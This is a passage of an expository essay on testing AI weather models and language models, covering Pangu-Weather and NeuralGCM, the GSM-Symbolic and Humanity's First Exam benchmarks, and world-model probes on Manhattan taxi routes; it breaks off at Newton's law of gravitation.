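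A threshold was predictable, because meteorologists think a low must already have some strength to develop before it drifts out of favourable surroundings. That reasoning doesn't give a value of 5 hPa, so the figure describes the network's behaviour and doesn't confirm a prediction.

The other two experiments also gave plausible results. A disturbance over the North Pacific grew into realistic winter storms, and the same experiment in summer produced much weaker ones. The last experiment started with a low that had no wind around it. Air first rushed inwards, then turned clockwise, and after six hours it blew almost parallel to the lines of equal height, as it should at that latitude.

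These are fairly strict tests, because a network that responded arbitrarily would be unlikely to get the place, direction and timing right in four situations. However, Hakim and Masanam chose the experiments subjectively, judged the results against published theory and did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model. They describe the agreement as "qualitative, if not quantitative", so the tests provide little evidence about whether the responses were the right size.

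The response also does not establish Hakim and Masanam's conclusion that Pangu-Weather "encodes realistic physics". The model does not calculate condensation. They write that its weights contain an association between water vapour and storm development, and such an association would be enough to make the dry storm decay.

### Smooth forecasts and weak updraughts

In *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023), Massimo Bonavita of ECMWF checked, without altering the inputs, whether the variables in Pangu-Weather's ordinary forecasts were consistent with one another.

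Pangu-Weather's forecasts were too smooth. Its grid points are about 28 km apart, but its forecasts lost detail at scales below 500 to 700 km. More than five days ahead, it forecast a central pressure of 986 hPa for Typhoon Doksuri in 2023. The IFS forecast 957 hPa, and the real storm reached 944 hPa (lower pressure means a stronger storm).

Training encourages smooth forecasts. Suppose a storm will hit one of three towns, each equally likely, with winds of 30 m/s there and 10 m/s in the other two. A forecaster who picks a town is right one time in three and has an average error of 8.9 m/s. A forecaster who predicts 10 m/s everywhere always misses the storm but has an average error of only 6.7 m/s. Pangu-Weather's developers trained it to minimise this kind of error. Bonavita concludes that smoothness explains at least part of the model's advantage in accuracy.

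Away from the equator, the wind mostly follows the pressure pattern, and the small part that doesn't is linked to rising air and rain. In Pangu-Weather's forecasts, this part was too weak and weakened further at longer lead times. Over a few days in September 2023, the vertical motion implied by its winds was about 40% weaker than in a physics-based model with the same nominal resolution. This result is compatible with the wind experiment, since a network can turn the wind the correct way and still produce too little of the motion that makes rain.

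Newer models trained on a different score have largely fixed the smoothing. Many now produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that should cover the range of possible weather, and training rewards the whole set instead of a single forecast that averages the possibilities. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, ran four ensemble models for five days from a date in June 2021. Three of them (GenCast, AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3) had realistic amounts of energy in small weather features. But none of the three passed energy from small features to large ones as the physics-based ensemble did, and in GenCast and AIFS-ENS energy built up at small scales. Models that produce a single forecast can still smooth too much. *Varda-single-1.0* (2026), which describes a new 1 km model for Switzerland trained on squared error, reports that the model flattens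 peaks in rain and wind.

### Tiny errors that should grow

The butterfly effect is a harder test. In the atmosphere, a tiny error in the starting conditions should grow extremely fast in thunderstorms, then spread to larger weather systems. The smaller the error, the faster it should grow at first, which limits useful forecasts to about two weeks however good the observations are.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, started five forecasts that differed by only a thousandth of today's usual uncertainty and measured their spread by the variance of the wind. In three days, the spread grew by a factor of about 3 in Pangu-Weather. In ICON, a physics-based model, it ended up about 100,000 times larger than in Pangu-Weather. When the initial differences were the usual size, the spread grew at similar rates in both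 models after the first day.

Pangu-Weather's mistake implies that reducing the starting error could extend useful forecasts indefinitely. After the first day, the variance of its forecasts grew exponentially at a rate of about 2.2 per day. Cutting the starting error tenfold cuts the variance a hundredfold, which adds ln(100)/2.2, or about two days, of useful forecast. Each further tenfold cut would add another two days. In ICON the gains shrink, and by the researchers' later measure they stop at 12 to 13 days.

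*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) tested six AI models for six features of the butterfly effect, such as whether errors first grow where it rains. No model reproduced them consistently. Some showed fast early error growth, and GraphCast's results indicated a predictability limit of about 15 days, but the cause was rounding errors and other numerical noise on graphics processors. When the researchers ran FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared. A test of the growth rate alone would have passed these models even though numerical noise caused the growth.

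The ensemble study by Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues also reports trouble with fast early growth, but it is weaker evidence on this point. The researchers did not start the models from tiny differences, and in three of the four models the spread at small scales was already close to the level at which it had stopped growing in the physics-based ensemble.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small, fast motions. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Run on its own, the 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The 1-hour network showed something like it, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

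Errors could accumulate faster over 24 steps a day than over one simply because there are more steps, so the researchers also trained networks on a toy system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. In networks with the same design and step length, small errors grew rapidly, as in the butterfly effect, when the training data included the fast variables, but generally not when it left them out. The networks trained on the most complete data forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than those trained on the coarsest. By this account, leaving out some of the physics improves the forecast, because a network can learn the average effect of thunderstorms without reproducing the rapid error growth they cause.

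The evidence behind the test is also indirect, because nobody can run the real atmosphere twice with one tiny change. The expected growth of that change comes from theory and physics-based simulations. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that an AI model is not wrong just because it disagrees with a numerical one.

### Warmer seas

NeuralGCM solves the equations of motion for large-scale winds and uses a neural network for smaller processes such as cloud formation. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) first tests it on a version of Hakim and Masanam's winter storm experiment, adding a comparison with 526 observed storms. NeuralGCM's storms matched the observed ones well for two days, but by the third day they were 50% to 63% too large or too strong.

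They then warmed the sea surface everywhere by 2 °C or 4 °C and ran three 36-year simulations at each level of warming. In most regions, sea temperatures rarely vary by more than 2 °C from year to year, so the larger change lies well outside the training data. They compared the results with those of seven physics-based climate models under 4 °C of warming.

| Change per 1 °C of sea warming | Physics-based models, +4 °C | NeuralGCM, +2 °C | NeuralGCM, +4 °C |
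|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature near the surface | 1.05 °C | 0.97 °C | 0.75 °C |
| Precipitation | 3.4% | 4.2% | 4.1% |

Chen, Leung and colleagues call these responses comparable, which is fair for 2 °C. At 4 °C, NeuralGCM warmed the air by about 3.0 °C in total instead of 4.2 °C, a shortfall they attribute to missing land feedbacks. In 20 shorter runs of one year each, the figure at 4 °C was 0.89, which is closer but still low.

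NeuralGCM did worse on winds. In the physics-based models, the westerly jet streams in both hemispheres move towards the poles by about 0.4° of latitude per degree of sea warming. NeuralGCM showed no clear shift in the north and moved the southern jet 0.64° towards the equator, so it got the sign of the southern shift wrong.

NeuralGCM also cooled the air too much just above the tropical weather layer. In the historical data, the lower atmosphere warmed while the air above it cooled, mainly because of carbon dioxide and ozone loss. NeuralGCM has neither as an input, and the researchers think it learned to link the warming directly to the cooling. That link from the historical records may not hold in the experiment, as with the river-flow networks that used temperature as a stand-in for sunshine.

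### Good tracks, wrong winds

Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* (2026) describes a study by Yanmo Weng, Avantika Gori and colleagues that tested two models, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, on about 200 storms from 2020 to 2025, all outside the models' training periods. Both models predicted the storms' paths and landfalls very well. Aurora's storm strengths were close to those in the ERA5 reanalysis, while Pangu-Weather had larger errors for the most intense storms. ERA5 underestimates peak strength, so a forecast can match it and still be too weak.

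The researchers also tested whether wind and pressure fit together. In a mature hurricane they should roughly obey

V²/r + fV = (1/ρ) · dp/dr

where V is the wind speed, r the distance from the centre, f the effect of the Earth's rotation, ρ the density of the air and dp/dr how steeply the pressure rises outwards. If the pressure rises by 1 hPa every 5 km at a distance of 50 km from the centre, the wind there should be about 28 m/s at 20° latitude. A forecast of 40 m/s with the same pressures would look convincing on a map but break the balance.

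Both models departed notably from this balance, particularly near storm centres, and tended to make the inner core too large. Such errors matter little for deciding which stretch of coast to warn, but they can distort estimates of wind damage and storm surge.

Despite such faults, leading forecasting centres are putting AI models into operation. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report this adoption, and also that these AI models beat the best physics-based models on a wide range of common accuracy measures. Those measures mostly reflect large-scale weather, so a model can score well and still get the winds near a storm's centre wrong.

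### Which uses the failures affect

A forecaster deciding on an evacuation should use the most accurate track forecast, even if the model that produced it doesn't reproduce the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig found no sign that this failure harms current forecasts, because errors in the starting conditions are still large enough to grow in a different way, which AI models do reproduce. They estimate that the butterfly effect would begin to dominate only if those errors fell to about a tenth or a fifth of their present size. One possible exception is heavy thunderstorms over a continent, where small errors may already spoil some forecasts.

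Forecasters also find out within days whether they were right, and can correct a model that regularly makes storms too weak. Such correction works less well for rare events. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list unprecedented extremes among the known failures of AI weather models, and ask whether the missing small-scale physics is part of the cause.

Pangu-Weather is suitable for some research questions but not others. Hakim and Masanam suggest using it to try out many ideas before running the best ones in a physics-based model. In Selz and Craig's first study, each Pangu-Weather experiment took 16 processor-core hours, while the most detailed experiment with ICON, a physics-based model, took 1.3 million. Hakim and Masanam's tests support this use for questions about where a large disturbance travels. But a government deciding whether to pay for much better weather observations should not rely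 on Pangu-Weather to estimate the benefit, because its results would wrongly imply that every tenfold improvement adds two days of useful forecasts.

Climate projections carry the greatest risk, because nobody can check them for decades. If a planner used NeuralGCM to estimate how southern rainfall will shift in a much warmer world, the model's error in the jet stream's direction could mislead them, even if the model forecasts next week's weather well.

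## Language model benchmarks that change the question

Meteorologists can test a weather model against a theory of the atmosphere. No comparable theory predicts how a language model's answer should change when someone edits the question, but testers can judge this from their knowledge of the language and the subject. For example, a complaint about a restaurant in Lisbon is still a complaint if the tester changes the city to Porto. Two papers from 2020 turned this kind of knowledge into systematic tests, and later benchmarks apply the same idea to harder material.

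### Three kinds of expected response

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro et al., 2020) introduced CheckList, a method, with free software, for testing language models roughly as programmers test code. The tester lists abilities that a model should have, such as coping with negation, and writes many short cases for each one. Some cases are plain questions with known answers. Others are metamorphic tests, in which the tester edits an input and compares the outputs. In an *invariance test*, the edit should not change the output, and in a *directional expectation test*, it should move the output in a known direction.

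In the same year, Gardner and colleagues proposed *contrast sets*. Experts on a dataset make small edits to its test items, usually changing the right answer.

The table shows one made-up item of each kind, for a model that rates how positive a review is. The original review is "We ate in Lisbon, and I would happily go back."

| Test | Edited review | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | We ate in Porto, and I would happily go back. | The rating stays the same |
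| Directional expectation | We ate in Lisbon, and I would happily go back. The soup was cold. | The rating does not rise |
| Contrast set | We ate in Lisbon, and I would happily never go back. | The rating flips to negative |

A model that only detects cheerful words would pass the first two tests, but "happily" would make it fail the third. A model that gives every review the same middling rating would also pass the first two, because they compare outputs with each other and not with the correct answers. The contrast set reveals that both models are wrong, but only because someone worked out the correct answer for the edited item.

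Ribeiro and colleagues found many failures in commercial sentiment analysis systems, including new bugs in one that its own team had already tested extensively. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and found that models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original test items. Both studies tested models far weaker than today's, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

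### School problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It became a standard benchmark for language models, and since its questions are public, some of them may be in the models' training data. A model that had memorised an answer would then appear to have worked it out.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested this by turning 100 of the questions into templates. Each template replaces the names and numbers with variables, gives each variable a range, and adds conditions, such as requiring a whole-number answer. A made-up example is "*Name* buys *n* boxes of *k* pencils and gives away *g*. How many are left?" The answer is always n·k − g, so it is 30 for 3 boxes of 12 with 6 given away, and 52 for 4 boxes of 15 with 8 given away. Changing the name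 is an invariance test. Changing the numbers is a stricter test because the formula determines exactly what the new answer should be.

The researchers generated 50 versions of each question, which gave them 50 sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models from 2024 and earlier. They reported several results:

- A model's score varied from set to set. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, and about 15 points for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini.
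- For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the scores on the new versions.
- New numbers lowered scores more than new names did.
- Extra steps in a problem, such as a further discount on a phone bill, also lowered scores.
- An added clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer lowered scores by up to 65%.

Mirzadeh and colleagues took all these results as support for the hypothesis that the models were matching questions to similar ones from training instead of reasoning logically. The result about extra steps adds little support, because anyone should make more mistakes on harder problems.

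### How much of the variation is chance

In 2025 Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected, in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, that chance could explain much of the variation between sets. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting any question right. On a set of 100 questions, its score has a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points. Among 50 such sets, the best and the worst typically differ by about 4.5 standard deviations, which is 18 points. This is a little too high for a real test, because some questions are easier than others. If the model always got half the questions right and had a 60% chance on each of the rest, the expected gap would be about 16 points. Gaps of 12 and 15 points are therefore unremarkable. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought that a pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary so much when only the names changed,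 but a pupil who makes careless slips on a fifth of the questions would.

The higher scores on the original questions are harder to attribute to chance. If the new versions were no harder and the models' scores were independent, at least 21 of 25 models would score higher on the originals only about once in 2,000 times. But the scores are not independent, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to have convenient numbers, every model would have benefited.

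Memorisation could also explain the result. A model might recognise a familiar problem under new names and recall the old answer, which would be wrong only if the numbers had changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept their numbers close to the original ranges and checked that models could still do the arithmetic, which makes it less likely that harder arithmetic caused the drop. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, so any memorisation affected some models much more than others.

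### When is a clause irrelevant?

The most widely cited result came from the problems with irrelevant clauses. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Across all these problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

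A small kiwi is still a kiwi, so 185 is wrong. It is less clear whether other added clauses should change the answer, and a rerun of the experiment in March 2026 showed how much this ambiguity matters. The original questions with added clauses were never public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 then answered them, and accuracy dropped much as it had in 2024.

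Next, GPT-5.5 checked whether each clause was irrelevant, and passed only 117 of the 945. It accepted the remark that four boys were siblings of some of the girls, which changes no count. It rejected one saying that officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and confirmed that they were worth two points instead of three. Someone adding up the player's points could reasonably take that into account. On the 117 questions whose clauses passed, the three models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points, which could be due to chance.

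GPT-4o was in the original study, so better models cannot be the whole explanation. Much of the original drop probably came from questions on which a careful reader might also have given answers that were marked wrong. The testers, like the modellers in Rykiel's account who had misread their data, would have been right to check their own expectation before blaming the model.

The rerun also has weaknesses. With 117 questions and accuracy around 95%, each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a small real effect could go unnoticed. A language model also screened the clauses for irrelevance, and it may have kept the ones that are unlikely to mislead language models. When a second model did the screening, it kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the drops in accuracy were still no larger than chance could explain. But the two models often disagreed about individual clauses,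 and human judges would have been a more independent check.

Elementary arithmetic problems with changed names, numbers and clauses are largely no longer a useful test of the leading models of 2026. This does not show how the same models respond to edits in other subjects.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

A tester can also check whether a model's answers about a concept are consistent with each other. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a model explains a concept correctly but then misapplies it in ways no person would. They call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

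Their argument starts from exams written for people. An exam can test a concept with a few questions because people tend to misunderstand it in a few familiar ways, and examiners choose questions that expose those misunderstandings. If a pupil answers correctly, the examiner can be fairly sure that the pupil understands. But a language model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no pupil would, and still pass the exam. The examiner's questions then have the same limit as the data from the two rain gauges, because they rule out only the mistakes that people make.

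The researchers chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and tested seven models. Each model defined a concept, then had to recognise examples of it, write an example, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. In the paper's best-known case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that did not rhyme, and it recognised this when asked.

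The models' definitions were right about 94% of the time. When the definition was right, the "potemkin rate" was 55% for recognising examples and 40% for both writing and editing them.

The potemkin rate of 55% corresponds to an error rate of 27.5%. Someone who guesses whether a text is an example of a concept will be right half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make pure guessing score 100%. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this inflates the numbers. Rescaling for guesswork is legitimate, but comparing the 55% with the 6% of wrong definitions exaggerates the gap.

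The post also disputes the premise that people who can define a haiku can be assumed to understand one. People, too, can often state a rule but fail to apply it. Many students who can define a Nash equilibrium, for example, would struggle to find one in an unfamiliar game. The post acknowledges that this gap may be smaller in people than in models. A tester would need to give people the same tasks to establish that the models' errors are unlike human ones.

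The post is less critical of *incoherence*, another of the paper's measures. The model writes an example of a concept, then judges in a separate conversation whether the text is an example of that concept. If it says no, at least one of its answers is wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which. This test requires very little prior knowledge, but it can't detect a model that is wrong in the same way both times.

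Mancoridis and colleagues found such disagreements across models and concluded that they reflect "deeper internal incoherence in concept representations". This conclusion goes further than their evidence, which consists of the models' answers. A model might represent the concept of rhyme correctly and still choose a word that doesn't rhyme, because language models read text in chunks of several letters and get little direct information about how words sound. The measured inconsistency would be the same even though the model had failed to apply the concept rather than to represent it.

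### All sixteen answers right

The newest test of this kind measures whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, contains 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in each family differ in wording, objects or layout but share the same logic. One question shows a picture of a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. The benchmark's name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions.

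On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The researchers also used a stricter measure, family pass⁴. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, so a model that makes one mistake in 16 answers gets no credit for that family. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

To see how demanding this is, let p be the chance that a single answer is right. If errors are independent, meaning that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance of k right answers in a row is p multiplied by itself k times:

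P(all k right) = p^k

| Chance that one answer is right | All 4 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 85% |
| 98% | 92% | 72% |
| 95% | 81% | 44% |
| 90% | 66% | 19% |

If errors were independent, models with 96% to 98% accuracy would get all 16 answers right for only 52% to 72% of families. The five leading models did much better. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. The model got all 16 answers right for 92.4% of families, compared with the 70% expected if its errors were independent.

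The errors must therefore cluster. If all of Astra's errors fell in the 7.6% of families that it failed, about 29% of its answers in those families would be wrong and all its other answers would be right. The true pattern is probably less tidy. If Astra instead got a few families wrong every time and the rest right, it would have a perfect result for nearly 98% of families. But the top five models solved every family at least once by the exam's measure of capability.

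If a model's errors are independent, any question can go wrong, but asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer removes most of the mistakes. If errors cluster, most questions are safe and a few are unreliable. Repeating those few helps little if the model usually gives the same wrong answer, so it is more useful to find out which questions they are.

Whether errors are independent or clustered also matters for longer tasks. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most tasks with many steps, because small error rates compound. If errors are independent, a model with 97% accuracy per step will fail most tasks of 23 or more steps. If they are clustered, an agent might complete hundreds of steps of one kind but repeatedly fail at counting objects in a photograph.

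Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects made up another 23%. Longer reasoning helped the models much less with these questions than with text.

### Choosing questions that models get wrong

The exam's scores don't estimate how often a model fails at everyday questions, because the researchers looked for questions that models get wrong. Each family started from a question that at least one of five models had answered wrongly in four tries in May or June 2026. The question also had to be easy to explain and easy for people, and a wrong answer had to look absurd. The exam therefore leaves out questions that all five models answered reliably, which are common in ordinary use.

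The choice of those five models may also have affected the ranking. They came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. If a company's newer models share weaknesses with its older ones, the exam is harder for models from those three companies than for others.

The claim that the questions are "easy for people" also needs qualifying. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each starting question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The leading models score higher than that on a single attempt, though on the whole set of questions, not just the starting ones. The models' 85.8% for all 16 answers cannot be compared with the raters' 90.8% for one. If people's errors were independent, people would get all 16 answers right in only about 21% of families at that rate, but their errors probably cluster too, on the questions they misread.

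Small differences between models mean little, because the exam has only 136 families of questions. A score of 92.4% has a margin of error of roughly 4 or 5 points. Kelly and colleagues calculated their margins by resampling whole families instead of single questions. This is right because a model that gets one question wrong tends to get similar ones wrong too, so four similar questions provide less evidence than four unrelated ones.

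The larger gaps between models are informative. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right for 80.5% of families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models for 18.6%. Twelve representative models all scored between 98.5% and 100% on solving each family at least once, so a buyer who looked only at that measure would see almost no difference.

### From answers to reasoning

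All of these benchmarks measure a model's responses, not the mechanism that produces them. For example, two models could answer all 50 versions of the pencil problem correctly. One works out what the problem describes, so it multiplies the number of boxes by the pencils in each and subtracts the number given away. The other was trained on thousands of similar problems, recognises "boxes of" and "gives away", and applies a stored formula. To tell them apart by their answers, the tester needs a problem that breaks the formula, such as one in which a friend gives some pencils back. If the second model has a stored formula for that too, the tester needs another problem. As the stored formulas cover more cases, the difference matters less for predicting answers, although the mechanisms still differ.

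A failure rules out more, because a model that always followed the rules of arithmetic and read every question literally would not have answered 185 to the kiwi problem. But the failure does not show what the model did instead, since two explanations predict the same wrong answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought that models converted statements into operations without understanding them. The rerun suggests that models often assumed the questioner had mentioned a detail for a reason, a mistake a person might make out of politeness.

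The models' written steps are also output, so they may not describe the computation that produced the answer. For example, o1-mini wrote that it needed to subtract the five smaller kiwis, which seems to explain its answer, but checking that explanation requires tracing what happens inside the model.

### What reviews of benchmarks ask for

Reviews of AI benchmarks have become stricter about what a score can support, but most of their demands concern the test rather than how the model works. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical methods to compare models, so the dispute over chance variation in GSM-Symbolic seems typical of the field. The review's recommendations include defining the ability to be measured, guarding against leaked test questions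 and analysing errors. Error analysis comes closest to examining how a model works, because a pattern of mistakes can suggest a cause, but the analyst still has to infer that cause from the model's answers.

Salaudeen and colleagues name five main forms of validity:

- *Content validity* is whether the test covers the relevant cases.
- *Criterion validity* is whether its scores agree with, or predict, some accepted outside standard.
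- *Construct validity* is whether it measures the intended ability.
- *External validity* is whether its results carry over to other settings.
- *Consequential validity* concerns the effects of using the test.

None of the five requires evidence about how the model produces its answers. Instead, the framework requires more evidence for broader claims. A high score on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is reasonable evidence that a model can solve textbook linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. This matters in practice because the EU's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk. The same principle applies to the tests in this section. A model's score on reworded arithmetic problems supports a claim about its performance on such problems, but a claim about "genuine reasoning" needs much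 more evidence.

One account of validity does require a mechanism. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, rejects this standard as too demanding for language models. He argues that researchers have found internal mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. He wants to keep talking about abilities in the meantime, because people find this useful for describing and predicting what models do.

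Freiesleben prefers an approach that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. Researchers first write down how an ability should relate to others, for example that good reasoning should go along with good working memory, and then check whether test scores show those relations. This kind of prior knowledge makes a benchmark harder to pass by accident. But the expected relations come from studies of people, and Freiesleben accepts that language models may turn out to be organised differently. If a model reasons well but has poor working memory, researchers must decide whether the problem lies in the model, the benchmark or the human theory, and more scores alone may not settle it.

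## Models trained on planetary orbits and city streets

Two studies led by Keyon Vafa of Harvard tested whether a network that predicts sequences well has also learned the structure behind them, often called a "world model". The tests used two sources of exact rules: a street map, which lists every legal turn, and Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the sun's pull on a planet at any distance.

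### Taxi rides through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on routes between Manhattan taxi pickup and drop-off points. Each route consists of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as north, north, east. The transformers learned to predict the next direction without access to the map, which has 4,580 intersections.

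The researchers made three training sets from these trips and trained a network on each: shortest routes, shortest routes with random variation to imitate traffic, and random walks. On the usual test, nearly 100% of each network's predicted turns were legal.

That test can be very easy to pass. The paper's example is a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

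### Two measures on a small grid

The paper's own measures look further ahead than one turn. A grid of eight intersections with two-way streets is enough to show how they work:

```
A – B – C – D
|   |   |   |
E – F – G – H
```

*Sequence compression* tests whether a model treats equivalent states alike. From A, going east then south leads to F, and so does going south then east. Any continuation that is legal after one route is therefore legal after the other. The tester has the model generate 30 continuations after the first route and checks whether it also accepts them after the second, meaning that it gives every turn a probability above 1%. If it rejects even one, the pair scores 0. Otherwise the pair scores 1. This is a "no change" metamorphic test. (In the study, two routes count as equivalent only if they also have the same destination.)

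*Sequence distinction* tests whether a model treats different states differently. B and C both allow a turn west, east or south, so the next turn cannot tell them apart, but a longer continuation can. Going east twice is legal from B and runs off the grid from C. Ignoring continuations that merely extend a shorter one, there are three such differences within three turns. Suppose a model responds like this:

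| Continuation | Legal from B | Legal from C | Model accepts from B | Model accepts from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, east | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| South, east, east | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| East, south, east | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| South, west | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

*Recall* is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, which is one in three here. *Precision* is the share of the model's differences that are real. The model distinguishes B from C in the first and last rows, but only the difference in the first row is real, so its precision is one half.

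These are the results for Manhattan, along with the share of routes that stayed valid when the researchers forced random detours:

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid, no detours | Valid, 1% detours | Valid, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest, with variation | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 0% |
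| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 74% |

The training data partly explains the low scores in the first two rows. Shortest routes contain no wasteful turns, so a network trained on them should give many legal turns a probability below 1%, and the measures count those turns as rejected. The random-walk network's scores are easier to interpret. It almost always distinguished different places, but half the time it treated two routes to the same place differently.

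The detours are a more practical test. The shortest routes averaged just under 40 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would affect about a third of trips. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour usually made the route invalid.

The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route included an impossible turn. The resulting map had streets that crossed over others and streets labelled north-west that ran east. As a control, they took correct routes and added random errors at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the true street map.

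### An accurate map inside the network

The routes are evidence of how the network responds to inputs, but the claim that its internal map is incoherent is about its mechanism. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) directly examined the mechanism of the network trained on random walks and found an accurate map.

They could read the taxi's position from the numbers the network computes internally. For 99.6% of intersections, this reading was right at least 90% of the time. To test whether the network uses this information, they changed the internal position to a different intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that leads to the destination from the new position. It never did without the edit, and it did 8% of the time with edits towards random intersections.

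The network's errors came from misidentifying its position on this map. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the current position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can dominate and favour a turn that is illegal at the real one. The signal was weakest after 60 or more turns with the destination still at least 20 turns away. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the routes that Beckmann and colleagues generated to repeat the map test. Strengthening the correct signal only partly repaired the network. Success with adversarial detours, which force the turn the network rates least likely, rose from 63% to 72%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

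The compression score magnifies small errors because one wrongly rejected turn fails a whole pair of routes. If a network wrongly rejects one turn in 1,000 and each of the 30 continuations has 30 turns, a pair would pass only about 41% of the time (0.999⁹⁰⁰). In all 146 pairs examined, the network's internal position was correct after both routes, yet 94 pairs failed because of errors later, along the continuations. When the researchers moved the destination further away, which lengthened the continuations, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

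The control map does not rule out this explanation, because its errors were random, while a network that loses track of its location outputs turns that fit a different intersection.

The original conclusion holds up better for the networks trained on shortest routes, in which Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% to 17% of intersections. The random-walk network still makes wrong turns, whatever their cause, but more training on long, winding trips may help more than a better map.

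More training did help in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025), where models went through the random-walk data six times instead of once. An ordinary transformer scored 0.65 on compression and produced valid routes 85% of the time with 75% random detours. Also training it to predict its own next internal state raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%. But compression doesn't reliably predict how well a model handles detours, since another training method in the same comparison scored only 0.32 on compression and still produced valid routes 87% of the time with detours.

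The two kinds of measure can also move in opposite directions. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), training a network to predict several turns at once improved compression but slightly lowered distinction precision.

### Orbits and the law of gravitation

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force:

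F = G·m1·m2 / r²

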